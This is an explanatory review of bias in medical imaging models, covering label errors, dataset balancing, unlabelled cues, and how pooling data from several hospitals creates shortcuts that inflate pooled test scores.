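Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, so it helps to know where the mistakes are. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for them that needs no correct labels, for models that outline structures in an image, such as a skin lesion. The researchers divide the training images into parts and predict the outlines in each part with a model trained on the others. They count a suspected error wherever a model confidently disagrees with a pixel's label. A higher rate of suspected errors in one group suggests label bias, and the direction of the disagreement shows whether that group's labelled outlines tend to be too large or too small.

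The suspected errors may be the models' own mistakes. The search could also miss an error so common in a group that the models have learned to repeat it.

If another group has more accurate outlines, Parikh and colleagues use it as a reference. Their model learns each group's style of outlining separately and then applies the reference group's style to everyone. Training also ignores the pixels near the edges of the less reliable outlines. This method reduced disparities when the researchers picked the right reference group. They also tested an automatic rule that picks the group with the lower loss early in training, but that group may have easier images rather than more accurate outlines.

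Another possible remedy is to prevent the model from using information about patients' groups. In the worked example with 20% women, this would lower the women's cut-off from 71% to 53% and raise the men's from 50% to 53%. However, a developer who tests on labels with the same errors would see no benefit. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) prove that if the training and test data have the same distribution, removing group information that the model would otherwise use also removes information that helps to predict the test labels. They think this is why earlier benchmarks found no consistent benefit from such methods.

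### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Wrong labels are one of three causes of disparity in Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), *No Fair Lunch*, a paper that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in revised form in 2024. It divides what an image shows into signs of the disease, $X_Z$, and signs of the patient's group, $X_A$. A dataset is unbiased if

$$P(Y\mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y\mid X_Z) ,$$

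where $Y$ is the label. In other words, once the signs of disease are known, the signs of the group say nothing more about the label. Three kinds of difference between groups can break this rule.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | Example | Effect of balancing by group and disease | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is in the dataset | Racial groups have unequal access to the skin clinic that supplies the images | Can remove the difference | Resampling, or collecting the missing patients |
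| Presentation | How the disease looks | One region refers patients for ultrasound later than another | Leaves the images different | Collecting images at comparable stages |
| Annotation | How people or software label the same disease | Labelling software reads English reports better than Spanish ones | Leaves the wrong labels in place | Relabelling everyone by the same rules |

Bernhardt and colleagues had used a similar list in the dispute over the 2021 underdiagnosis study.

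Balancing is not always right for a difference in prevalence either. Jones and colleagues ask whether the difference would still exist where clinics will use the model. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so a model that reads brain scans should take signs of age into account. Balancing by age and diagnosis would distort the model's risk scores, as weighting did in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. Standard training is more suitable here, and giving the model the patient's age may also help.

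Presentation can also differ for biological reasons. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. More images of men with breast cancer would help a model learn what it looks like in men, but the disease may still be harder to see in one sex, so part of any gap may be noise that more data cannot remove. An unwanted difference in presentation is harder to correct, and the authors know of no general method other than collecting better data.

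The training data alone cannot show which cause produced a disparity. Suppose 20% of the men and 10% of the women in a dataset are labeled as having a disease. Women may have the disease half as often, sick women may be less likely to reach the clinic, or doctors may miss half of the women's cases. Balancing is appropriate if sick women are less likely to reach the clinic. If the difference in prevalence is real, balancing makes the women's risk scores too high. If doctors missed half of the women's cases, balancing may bring the women's scores closer to the right level, but the missed cases remain labeled as healthy.

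Choosing a remedy therefore depends on knowing how a dataset was made, which is often poorly documented. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona et al., 2025) proposes a continuously updated review that links public medical datasets to problems discovered after their release. CheXpert was released without a datasheet, the recommended description of a dataset's origins and limits. Some of its creators published one later, but the original dataset does not link to it. Even a term such as "opacity" in a chest X-ray can mean different things in different countries, so two sets of careful labels may disagree.

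### A simulation with one planted cause

With real images, researchers rarely know every cause of a gap. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, therefore generated 2,002 artificial brain scans in which they controlled the cause. A small deformation in one brain region represented the disease. A second deformation, in a nearby region, was not part of the disease but appeared in 70% of the sick brains and 30% of the healthy ones. In a control version, the same brains lacked the second deformation.

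The table shows the results for groups with and without the planted deformation. In the control version, the groups contain the same simulated people.

| | True-positive rate, with / without | False-positive rate, with / without | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, standard training | 85% / 86% | 15% / 16% | 84.8% |
| Planted cause, standard training | 94% / 74% | 27% / 8% | 87.7% |
| Planted cause, weighting | 84% / 85% | 14% / 16% | 84.3% |
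| Planted cause, group information removed | 93% / 81% | 27% / 12% | 86.7% |

With standard training, the model used the planted deformation as a shortcut. Weighting by group and disease returned all four error rates almost to the control's level. Overall accuracy fell by 3.4 points, but only because the test scans also contained the shortcut, so a developer who chose the model with the best accuracy would have kept the biased one.

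Removing group information worked less well. The researchers trained the network until its features predicted the group no better than chance, but an 11-point gap in the true-positive rate remained. They suspect the planted feature was too similar to the disease for the network to separate them completely.

They also trained a separate model for each group. Even in the control version, this created a 23-point gap in the true-positive rate, only because one group's training set contained mostly sick brains and the other's mostly healthy ones.

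Balancing clearly worked here, under ideal conditions. The data had only one unwanted link, and the researchers had recorded the planted feature for every scan. Stanley and colleagues suggest that additional sources of bias may explain why weighting often fails on real images.

### When balancing removes a link

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) worked out conditions under which balancing is enough. Let $Y$ be the label and $Z$ the factor, such as the patient's sex, whose link to the label the developer wants to remove. Balancing on both makes $Y$ and $Z$ independent in the training data. But a model predicts from the image, and parts of the image may still connect $Y$ and $Z$.

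Let $S$ be the signs in the image that relate to the label and not to the factor, and $R$ everything else in the image. Balancing gives the best model, with equally good results however strong the link is in later use, if

$$S \perp Z \mid Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \perp (Y, S) \mid Z ,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the conditions apply to the original data. The left-hand condition requires that among patients with the same label, the useful signs do not depend on the factor. The right-hand one requires that once the factor is known, the rest of the image gives no further clue to the label or to the useful signs. The network also has to learn the useful signs properly, which balancing cannot ensure.

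The researchers tested this with images of handwritten digits. The model had to tell small digits from large ones, and the factor set the colour of a band of noise at the top of each image. In the original data, the colour strongly predicted the label. The researchers tested each model on images without this link.

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 38% |
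| Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, with a second factor | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, with colour set by both label and factor | 67% | 0% |

In the simple version, both conditions hold and balancing worked well.

In the version with a second factor, a green cross appeared at the top left or top right, and its position was also linked to the label. The researchers balanced only by label and noise colour, so the model could still use the cross's position. The pacemaker experiment by Alloula and colleagues had the same weakness when they balanced by sex and diagnosis. The remedy is to record the second factor and balance by it too.

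In the last version, the noise was one colour when the label and the factor were both 0, and another colour otherwise. If the four combinations of label and factor are equally common, the first colour always occurs with label 0, and the second occurs with label 1 two-thirds of the time. The colour therefore predicts the label even though the label and the factor are independent.

In this version, a penalty that made the model's scores independent of the factor among images with the same label greatly improved worst-group accuracy. When there was a second factor, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance. A developer who adds a penalty without knowing why balancing failed can therefore make the model worse.

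Schrouff and colleagues used this difference to investigate the blond-hair task in CelebA. Balancing by sex and hair colour raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. Starting from a network pretrained on other photographs improved both figures but did not close the gap. Adding the penalty while training on the original data reduced worst-group accuracy to 15%. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that some other attribute, which they could not identify, probably links sex and hair colour in these photographs.

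### When balancing creates a new link

Balancing can also make two previously independent variables dependent. For example, a model might predict from a review's text whether readers will rate it helpful. Two websites each have 200 reviews, 100 of them detailed. Readers on both sites prefer detailed reviews, but readers on site A rate more reviews helpful overall.

| | Site A, detailed | Site A, brief | Site B, detailed | Site B, brief |
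|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 90 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Rated unhelpful | 10 | 50 | 50 | 90 |

To balance by site and rating, a developer randomly cuts each of the four combinations to 60 reviews. Site A then has about 49 detailed reviews and 71 brief ones, while site B has about 71 detailed and 49 brief. The ratings no longer depend on the site, but the level of detail now does.

If the developer then adds a penalty to make the scores independent of the site, the model has to ignore some of the detail that makes a review helpful. Schrouff and colleagues saw this conflict with real Amazon reviews after altering common words to mark an artificial factor. Without balancing, a strong enough penalty gave steady results however closely the factor was linked to the rating. On balanced data, moderate penalties made the results less steady, and accuracy was lower overall.

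The problem arises because the text influences the rating. Balancing is safer in diagnosis, where the influence usually runs the other way because the disease causes the signs in the image. The direction of influence is less clear when the label is a radiologist's reading of the same image.

### Cues that nobody labelled

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) showed early on that hidden cues can survive balancing. They used two collections of everyday photographs: COCO, where the task is to list the objects in a picture, and imSitu, where the task is to name the activity. They removed pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women.

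They then trained a second classifier to guess the person's gender from the first model's scores alone. For comparison, they trained another to guess it from the correct labels, with enough random errors added to match the first model's accuracy. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from model's scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
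| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

After balancing, the labels contained almost no information about gender, but the models' scores still contained a good deal, and the difference between the two was as large as before. Balancing also reduced COCO from 22,826 training pictures to 6,156, and the model's F1 score fell from 54 to 43.

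The models may have relied on unlabeled things in the pictures. For example, a dataset may show men and women cooking equally often, but if children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children appear more often with women across all the pictures, so the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

Part of the difference may come from the measure, because a model's scores contain finer detail than yes-or-no labels. The measure also does not show how many more mistakes the models made for one gender. But the result shows that balancing every recorded label is not enough to remove gender from a model's output. Training the network to make gender harder to detect in its internal features reduced the difference by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

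### How clinics take the images

Medical images contain unlabelled cues too. Networks can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. Anatomy does not seem to be the main reason. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. For mammograms, breast density and age together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a model given the images.

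Part of the disparity comes from how clinics take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical settings, such as the view, contribute strongly to the recognition of race in chest X-rays. Lotter also reported that mitigating these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias.

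Balancing by race would not remove these differences in how images are taken. If a hospital more often X-rays one racial group in bed with a portable scanner, that group will still have more portable images after the developer equalises the number of images from each group. This may help explain why Alloula and colleagues improved accuracy by balancing views or scanner types, but not by balancing race. The remedies are to take images the same way for everyone, train on a single view, or balance the settings within each group.

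Developers can also remove parts of an image that may contain such cues. Sutariya and Petersen trained disease models on about 34,000 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, one per patient. In one version they cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs, and in another they masked everything except the lungs and a margin around them. They tested how well a simple classifier could recognise race from each model's features. The table shows results on CheXpert, which the models had not trained on.

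| | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average difference in disease AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masked outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Cropping made race slightly harder to recognise and slightly narrowed the gap in diagnosis, with almost no loss of accuracy. Masking hid race better but made diagnosis worse. On MIMIC-CXR itself, neither method made race much harder to recognise, and the gap was slightly larger with cropping (0.035) than without it (0.033). The models had little racial information to begin with, partly because the researchers had already excluded side views.

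Cropping also cannot remove differences within the lungs. Sutariya and Petersen cite a study in which race could be predicted from only the number of pixels at each brightness level. Where such differences come from equipment or exposure settings, clinics would have to standardise those settings when taking the X-ray.

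## What pooling hospitals' data adds, and the shortcuts it creates

Differences in equipment and exposure settings matter more when developers merge data from several hospitals, because a model can use them to tell which hospital an image came from. Merging gives the model more patients, and more varied ones, to learn from. But if a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, merging also creates a link between hospital and disease that neither dataset had on its own, and the model can use that link as a shortcut.

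The benefit of pooling is easiest to see at hospitals that supplied no training data. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a study of intensive care, explains that each hospital added to the training data makes a future hospital more likely to resemble at least one of them. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a model trained on two Dutch hospitals together did as well at each of them as a model trained there alone. At a third hospital, the pooled model's AUC was 0.711, slightly above the 0.697 and 0.705 of the two single-hospital models but below the 0.765 of a model trained on the third hospital's own patients. In chest X-rays, *CheXclusion* also reported smaller gaps by sex and age after pooling.

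### Predicting disease from the hospital alone

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. The disease is present in 30% of patients at hospital A and 5% at hospital B.

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 950 |

Imagine a model that can recognise the hospital but knows nothing about disease. It gives every A patient a score of 0.30 and every B patient a score of 0.05. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, because everyone there has the same score. In the pooled data, however, 86% of the sick patients come from A and 58% of the healthy ones come from B. If ties count as half, the AUC is

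$$0.857 \times 0.576 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.857 \times 0.424 + 0.143 \times 0.576) \approx 0.72 .$$

A model that gives everyone the same score has an average loss of 0.46. Recognising the hospital also lowers this loss to 0.40, so standard training pushes a network towards using the hospital's identity.

A real network would combine which hospital an X-ray came from with signs of disease in the image. Suppose an X-ray has a faint shadow that is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. The shadow raises the chance of disease from 30% to 63% at hospital A, but only from 5% to 17% at hospital B. With a threshold of 50%, the model flags patients with this shadow at A and clears those at B, including the ones who are sick.

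Both estimates are correct as long as the model is used only at these two hospitals and the disease rates do not change. They can be badly wrong at a third hospital whose images resemble A's or B's. They are also wrong if the disease rates differ only because A and B label their images differently.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how strong this effect can be with real X-rays. They trained networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both, and set aside 3,807 images from Indiana as an external test set.

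The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Part of the difference was real, because most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. But the software that labeled the Mount Sinai reports also counted cases where a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

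The table shows each network's AUC.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled network had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did no better than a network trained only on that hospital's data. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

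The pooled test can also hide missed cases at the hospital with less disease. About 92% of the test's pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, so a threshold that finds 95% of all cases could still miss more than half of those at the NIH.

Zech and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana. But 0.815 is also higher than the score there of either network trained on a single hospital's data, so pooling may have improved performance at Indiana while also producing a misleading test score. The Indiana data are too limited to confirm this, with only 39 cases of pneumonia and widely overlapping margins of error.

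A second experiment isolated the effect of disease rates. The researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
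| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the disease rates differed between the two hospitals, the better the network seemed to perform on new patients from those hospitals and, in most cases, the worse it did at Indiana. A developer who compared these networks only on the pooled test would have chosen the one with the lowest AUC at Indiana.

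A network can easily learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. One trained for this task was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side were a strong cue, but the network could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions alone, on average.

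The same problem can arise within one hospital, whose data may already come from several sources. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable scans taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department.

### When a second hospital makes results worse

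The Zech study covered one disease and one pair of training hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, ran a much broader test with MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH data and PadChest. They trained networks for nine labels: seven diseases, "any of these diseases" and "no finding".

For each label, they compared a network trained on one hospital's data with a network trained on data from that hospital and a second one. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals. The four datasets form 12 pairs of starting and added datasets, which gives 108 comparisons across nine labels.

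They judged the networks by worst-group accuracy. The groups are combinations of hospital and label, such as sick patients at the second hospital, not demographic groups. A high score therefore requires a network to recognise both sick and healthy patients at both hospitals.

These conditions favor pooling, because the added images come from one of the hospitals in the test. Even so, adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). Cutting the pooled set to the size of the original one raised that figure to 51%, so some of the benefit of pooling came from having more images.

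The pattern of errors suggests that the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut. In the example with hospitals A and B, the shortcut correctly classifies A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, and misclassifies the rest. In 37 of the 47 harmed cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom the shortcut classifies correctly and fell for the others. Using signs of disease correctly should not make results worse for either group.

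Pooling tended to do more harm when the added dataset had a lower disease rate than the original. Adding the NIH data, where most of the diseases are fairly rare, lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of comparisons, while adding MIMIC-CXR lowered it in 33%.

The effect also depended on the disease. Adding a hospital almost always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, even though the rates of both conditions vary a lot between the hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on which hospital an image came from when the disease itself is hard to see. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia.

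Those very low figures limit what the study can show. A network that gets only 16% of some group right is not ready for use, whether it was trained on data from one hospital or two. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the threshold, so adjusting it might have reversed some of the losses. The researchers used the same training settings for one hospital and for two, and they chose when to stop training without looking at results for the separate groups.

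Networks trained only to detect disease still learned to distinguish hospitals. A simple classifier could use their internal features to tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied no training images. The same features predicted disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy.

The researchers then trained networks to recognise the hospital from smaller and smaller squares at the centre of each X-ray. With squares of 8 by 8 pixels, the networks could distinguish MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy. They could identify which of the four datasets an image came from with 73% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Cropping out the edges of an X-ray, with their text and metal tokens, would therefore not hide the hospital.

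### Balancing disease rates between hospitals

One remedy is to make the disease equally common at every hospital in the training set. Compton and colleagues did this by dropping healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate. In the example, hospital B would keep its 50 sick patients but only 117 of its 950 healthy ones, which raises its disease rate to 30%. Which hospital an image came from then no longer predicts disease by itself, but B supplies 167 images instead of 1,000.

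Balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, but the balanced pool beat training on one hospital's data in only 33 of those 45. In the other 14 of the 47 cases, the developer would still have done better without the second hospital's data.

In 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing the pool gave worse results than leaving it unbalanced, probably because balancing left less data to train on. When the researchers compared balanced and unbalanced pools of the same size, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of all comparisons, down from about a quarter.

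The next table shows, for each added dataset, how often training on data from two hospitals gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on data from one. Each figure covers 27 comparisons.

| Added dataset | Pooled as it is | Pooled with equal disease rates |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 33% | 11% |
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |
| NIH | 59% | 22% |

For a given disease, balancing helped most when the two hospitals' rates of it were far apart, which makes sense because the shortcut is strongest then. When the rates are already similar, balancing has little to correct and still discards images. The study did not test weighting, which would keep every image but can lose its effect in large networks.

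### Why the link can survive balancing

Schrouff and colleagues showed that two variables can still be dependent given the image, even after balancing has made them independent overall. Differences between hospitals' scanners can cause this.

Suppose two hospitals each supply lung images from 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. The disease makes the lungs look hazy, and hospital A's scanner makes every image one step hazier than hospital B's does.

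| | Healthy patients | Sick patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 with light haze | 100 with heavy haze |
| Hospital B | 100 with no haze | 100 with light haze |

Half of the patients at each hospital are sick, so knowing the hospital alone doesn't help predict disease. But among the 200 images with light haze, every patient from B is sick and every patient from A is healthy. If $Y$ is disease, $Z$ is the hospital and $X$ is the image, then $Y$ and $Z$ are independent overall but dependent given $X$.

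If other parts of the image identify the hospital with certainty, the network can correct for the scanner's effect and classify everyone correctly. If it can use only the haze, it must give all images with light haze the same label, so it will either miss every sick patient at B or wrongly flag every healthy patient at A. Balancing the disease rates cannot prevent this, because the errors come from how the scanners change the images.

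So balancing may work less well when the hospital is harder to recognise. Compton and colleagues found that balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The hospital could be identified from the features of the atelectasis networks with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for the other labels. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single disease, and other differences could explain it.

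Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this problem in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. The method first makes the label independent of the unwanted factor in the training data. It then looks for image features that keep the two independent even among images that share those features, and chooses the ones most informative about the label. In the example, this would rule out haze but keep a sign of disease that looks the same on both scanners. The researchers used the method to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating the parts of the image outside the lungs as the unwanted factor. Their models could still predict pneumonia when the training data contained a strong misleading link.

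### Choosing which hospital to add

A developer often has to decide which of several outside datasets to use, if any. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) studied this choice with records from intensive care units at 12 US hospitals. The models used measurements from patients' stays to predict which patients would die. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing.

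More patients reduce the random part of a model's error, but patients from elsewhere make the training data less like the hospital where the model will work. Suppose $n_1$ patients come from a source at distance $d_1$ from that hospital's population and $n_2$ from a source at distance $d_2$. In the simplest case, the distance of the combined training set is the weighted average

$$d = \frac{n_1 d_1 + n_2 d_2}{n_1 + n_2} .$$

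If the first source is the hospital itself, with $d_1$ close to zero, any outside source raises $d$. Adding one helps only if the benefit of a larger sample outweighs the harm from the greater distance. Statistical distances do not generally combine this simply, but Shen and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of them, adding a sufficiently different source increases the distance.

The results varied by hospital. In logistic regression models, adding hospital 443's patients raised the AUC at one hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at another by 0.01. Differences in the hospitals' age, sex and racial mix did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another.

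A better guide was how well a simple classifier could tell the two hospitals' patients apart. Its average score is about 0.5 if the patients look alike and close to 1 if they look very different. The higher the score, the worse a model from one hospital tended to do at the other, although the correlation was weak (−0.30). For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The effect depended partly on the type of model, and a neural network improved slightly at hospital 443 even when the added data came from the three least similar hospitals.

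Better overall results did not always mean better results for the worst-served patients. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served demographic group from 58% to 83%. At hospital 199, the same strategy lowered it from 75% to 50%. The researchers think the small size of some groups likely explains the difference.

A follow-up study, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), looked at racial groups more closely. At one hospital, adding data from any of the other 11 improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". The study tested three ways of choosing a data source for a particular group: the one where the group had the largest share, the one with the most patients from the group, and the one whose patients from the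 group were most similar. None reliably predicted whether accuracy for the group would improve.

Accuracy was more closely related to whether the model predicted the outcome at the right rate in each group. If a model predicts death for 5% of a group in which 20% die, it must be wrong about at least 15% of them. In general,

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \left|\,\text{predicted rate} - \text{true rate}\,\right| .$$

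Because of this limit, some correlation between the two is automatic, so it is not strong evidence about what causes the gaps. It does suggest adding recalibration to pooling, an easy step that adjusts the model's scores after training to match the observed rates. Tan and colleagues got the best results for subgroups when they combined new data with recalibration.

### Pooling in larger models

Pretraining on a large collection of images does not remove the hospital shortcut. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested pooling with a network pretrained on mammograms. They trained only the final layer, first on data from a breast screening program in Newfoundland and Labrador, where suspicious findings are rare. They then added abnormal cases from two outside datasets, but no images of healthy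 women from either.

This is the most extreme form of the hospital shortcut, because every outside image is a positive example. On the Canadian test images, the AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one outside dataset, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, the model found between 53% and 55% of suspicious cases, down from 66%. The pretrained features could identify an image's dataset almost perfectly, even though the researchers had processed all the images the same way.

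The shortcut may not explain the whole loss. Every training batch had a fixed number of positive images, so the outside cases replaced Canadian ones. Because the outside datasets contained mostly obvious disease, the model was also trained on fewer of the subtle findings that matter in screening.

A similar problem arises when datasets cover different diseases. If one hospital never labeled a disease and the merged file records its images as free of it, the disease appears never to occur at that hospital. In *HarMoE*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH data and PadChest into 873,000 images with 229 possible labels. They avoided this problem by marking missing labels as unknown and leaving them out of the loss.

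Their network also has a small separate module for each dataset, meant to absorb that source's peculiarities. After training, they discard these modules and use only the shared part. On three outside test sets, the AUC was 2.9% to 4.6% higher than that of strong earlier models. The comparison shows that a carefully built pool can work well, but the earlier models had mostly learned from MIMIC-CXR alone, so the gain could come from the modules, the extra data, or both.

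Another option is to pool images without their labels. A network that never sees a diagnosis cannot learn that one hospital has more disease. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), networks were first trained on unlabeled X-rays from two sites, and a simple classifier then learned to detect pneumonia from one site's labels. Pooled pretraining raised the AUC at other sites by about 0.095. Training the network to hide which hospital an image came from made the hospital harder to recognise, but did not always improve diagnosis.

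Combining sources also helps with sleep recordings. In *SleepLM* (2026), pretraining on several sources instead of one raised the accuracy of sleep-stage classification from 77.0% to 79.6% on the original source and from 70.5% to 74.2% on an outside one. *OSF* (2026) found that several sources still worked better than one at the same sample size, so the benefit did not come only from having more recordings.

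Combining datasets did not help in a smaller test on retinal photographs. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained networks on two glaucoma datasets and tested them on a third. The average AUC was 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on a single dataset. Each dataset had only 485 to 705 images, and two sources may be too few to teach a network what varies between clinics. Widening the range of random color and brightness changes during training raised the AUC to 0.754 without any new patients.

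Even when a model is trained on a very large pool, its features still reflect which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models for microscope images of tissue. Only one represented biological features more strongly than those of the medical center, and the difference was slight. When classifiers built on these models mistook one type of cancer for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the other type from the same center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later analysis of 20 such models, in which those with more training data tended to be less affected by the center (correlation 0.69), but all were affected to some degree.

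Developers can reduce these traces after pretraining. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), additional training to reduce the effect of staining and scanner differences made every pathology model tested less sensitive to which center a slide came from, with little loss of information about the tissue.

A large hospital may not need outside data for some tasks. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) continued pretraining two existing models on chest X-rays from a single institution. For some tasks, 30,000 of these images were enough for the models to outperform publicly available foundation models at that institution.

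## How a pooled model can look fair overall and be biased within each dataset

The best-known evidence that pooling narrows subgroup gaps comes from *CheXclusion*, in which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained one network on each of the three American chest X-ray datasets and a fourth on all of them together. For each label, they subtracted the lowest group's true-positive rate (TPR) from the highest group's, then averaged these gaps over the labels. The pooled network had the smallest average gap, both between the sexes and among five age groups.

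| Training and test data | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Labels | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.190 | 0.413 | 14 | about 11,200 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.072 | 0.245 | 14 | about 37,200 |
| CheXpert | 0.062 | 0.270 | 14 | about 22,300 |
| All three | 0.045 | 0.215 | 8 | about 70,800 |

Combining large datasets may reduce the bias that comes from how each hospital collected its data, as the paper suggests, but its comparison does not show this. The paper tested each network on images from the same source as its training data, so the pooled network's figures describe a mixture of patients from all three hospitals. Learning whether pooling helped NIH patients would require testing the pooled network on those patients alone and comparing the resulting gap with 0.190.

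### Other possible reasons for the smaller gap

The pooled network covered only the eight labels that all three datasets share, and some of the largest gaps were on other labels. For example, the age gap for emphysema in the NIH data was 1.00, which means that the network trained on that data found every case in one age group and none in another. In MIMIC-CXR, the largest gap between the sexes (0.151) was for a widening of the central part of the chest, which is also not a shared label. Some of the other missing labels had tiny gaps, so it is hard to say how much the choice of labels changed the averages.

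The paper lists an AUC for each label, which makes the effect of the choice of labels easy to check. The MIMIC-CXR network averaged 0.834 over its 14 labels, and the pooled network averaged 0.859 over its eight. But the MIMIC-CXR network averaged 0.858 on those same eight labels, so the pooled network's higher average comes almost entirely from leaving out harder labels.

Chance also inflates gaps more in small test sets. The difference between the best and worst groups can never be negative, so random variation tends to make it larger. Suppose a model finds 70% of cases in each of two groups. The measured rates will differ by about 12 percentage points on average if the test set has 20 sick patients from each group, but by only about 4 if it has 200 from each. The pooled test set was more than six times the size of the NIH one, in which only about 110 images showed patients over 80. The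 paper's confidence intervals do not account for this effect, because they come from five training runs tested on the same patients.

### Different groups at different hospitals

The 2021 follow-up on underdiagnosis gives a reason to look at each hospital separately. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a higher underdiagnosis rate in women in the pooled data, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, but a higher rate in men in the NIH data. The age group with the highest rate was under 20 in MIMIC-CXR and the pooled data, 20 to 40 in CheXpert, and over 80 in the NIH data. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert supply 84% of the pooled images, so the pooled result could easily resemble theirs whatever the pattern in the NIH data.

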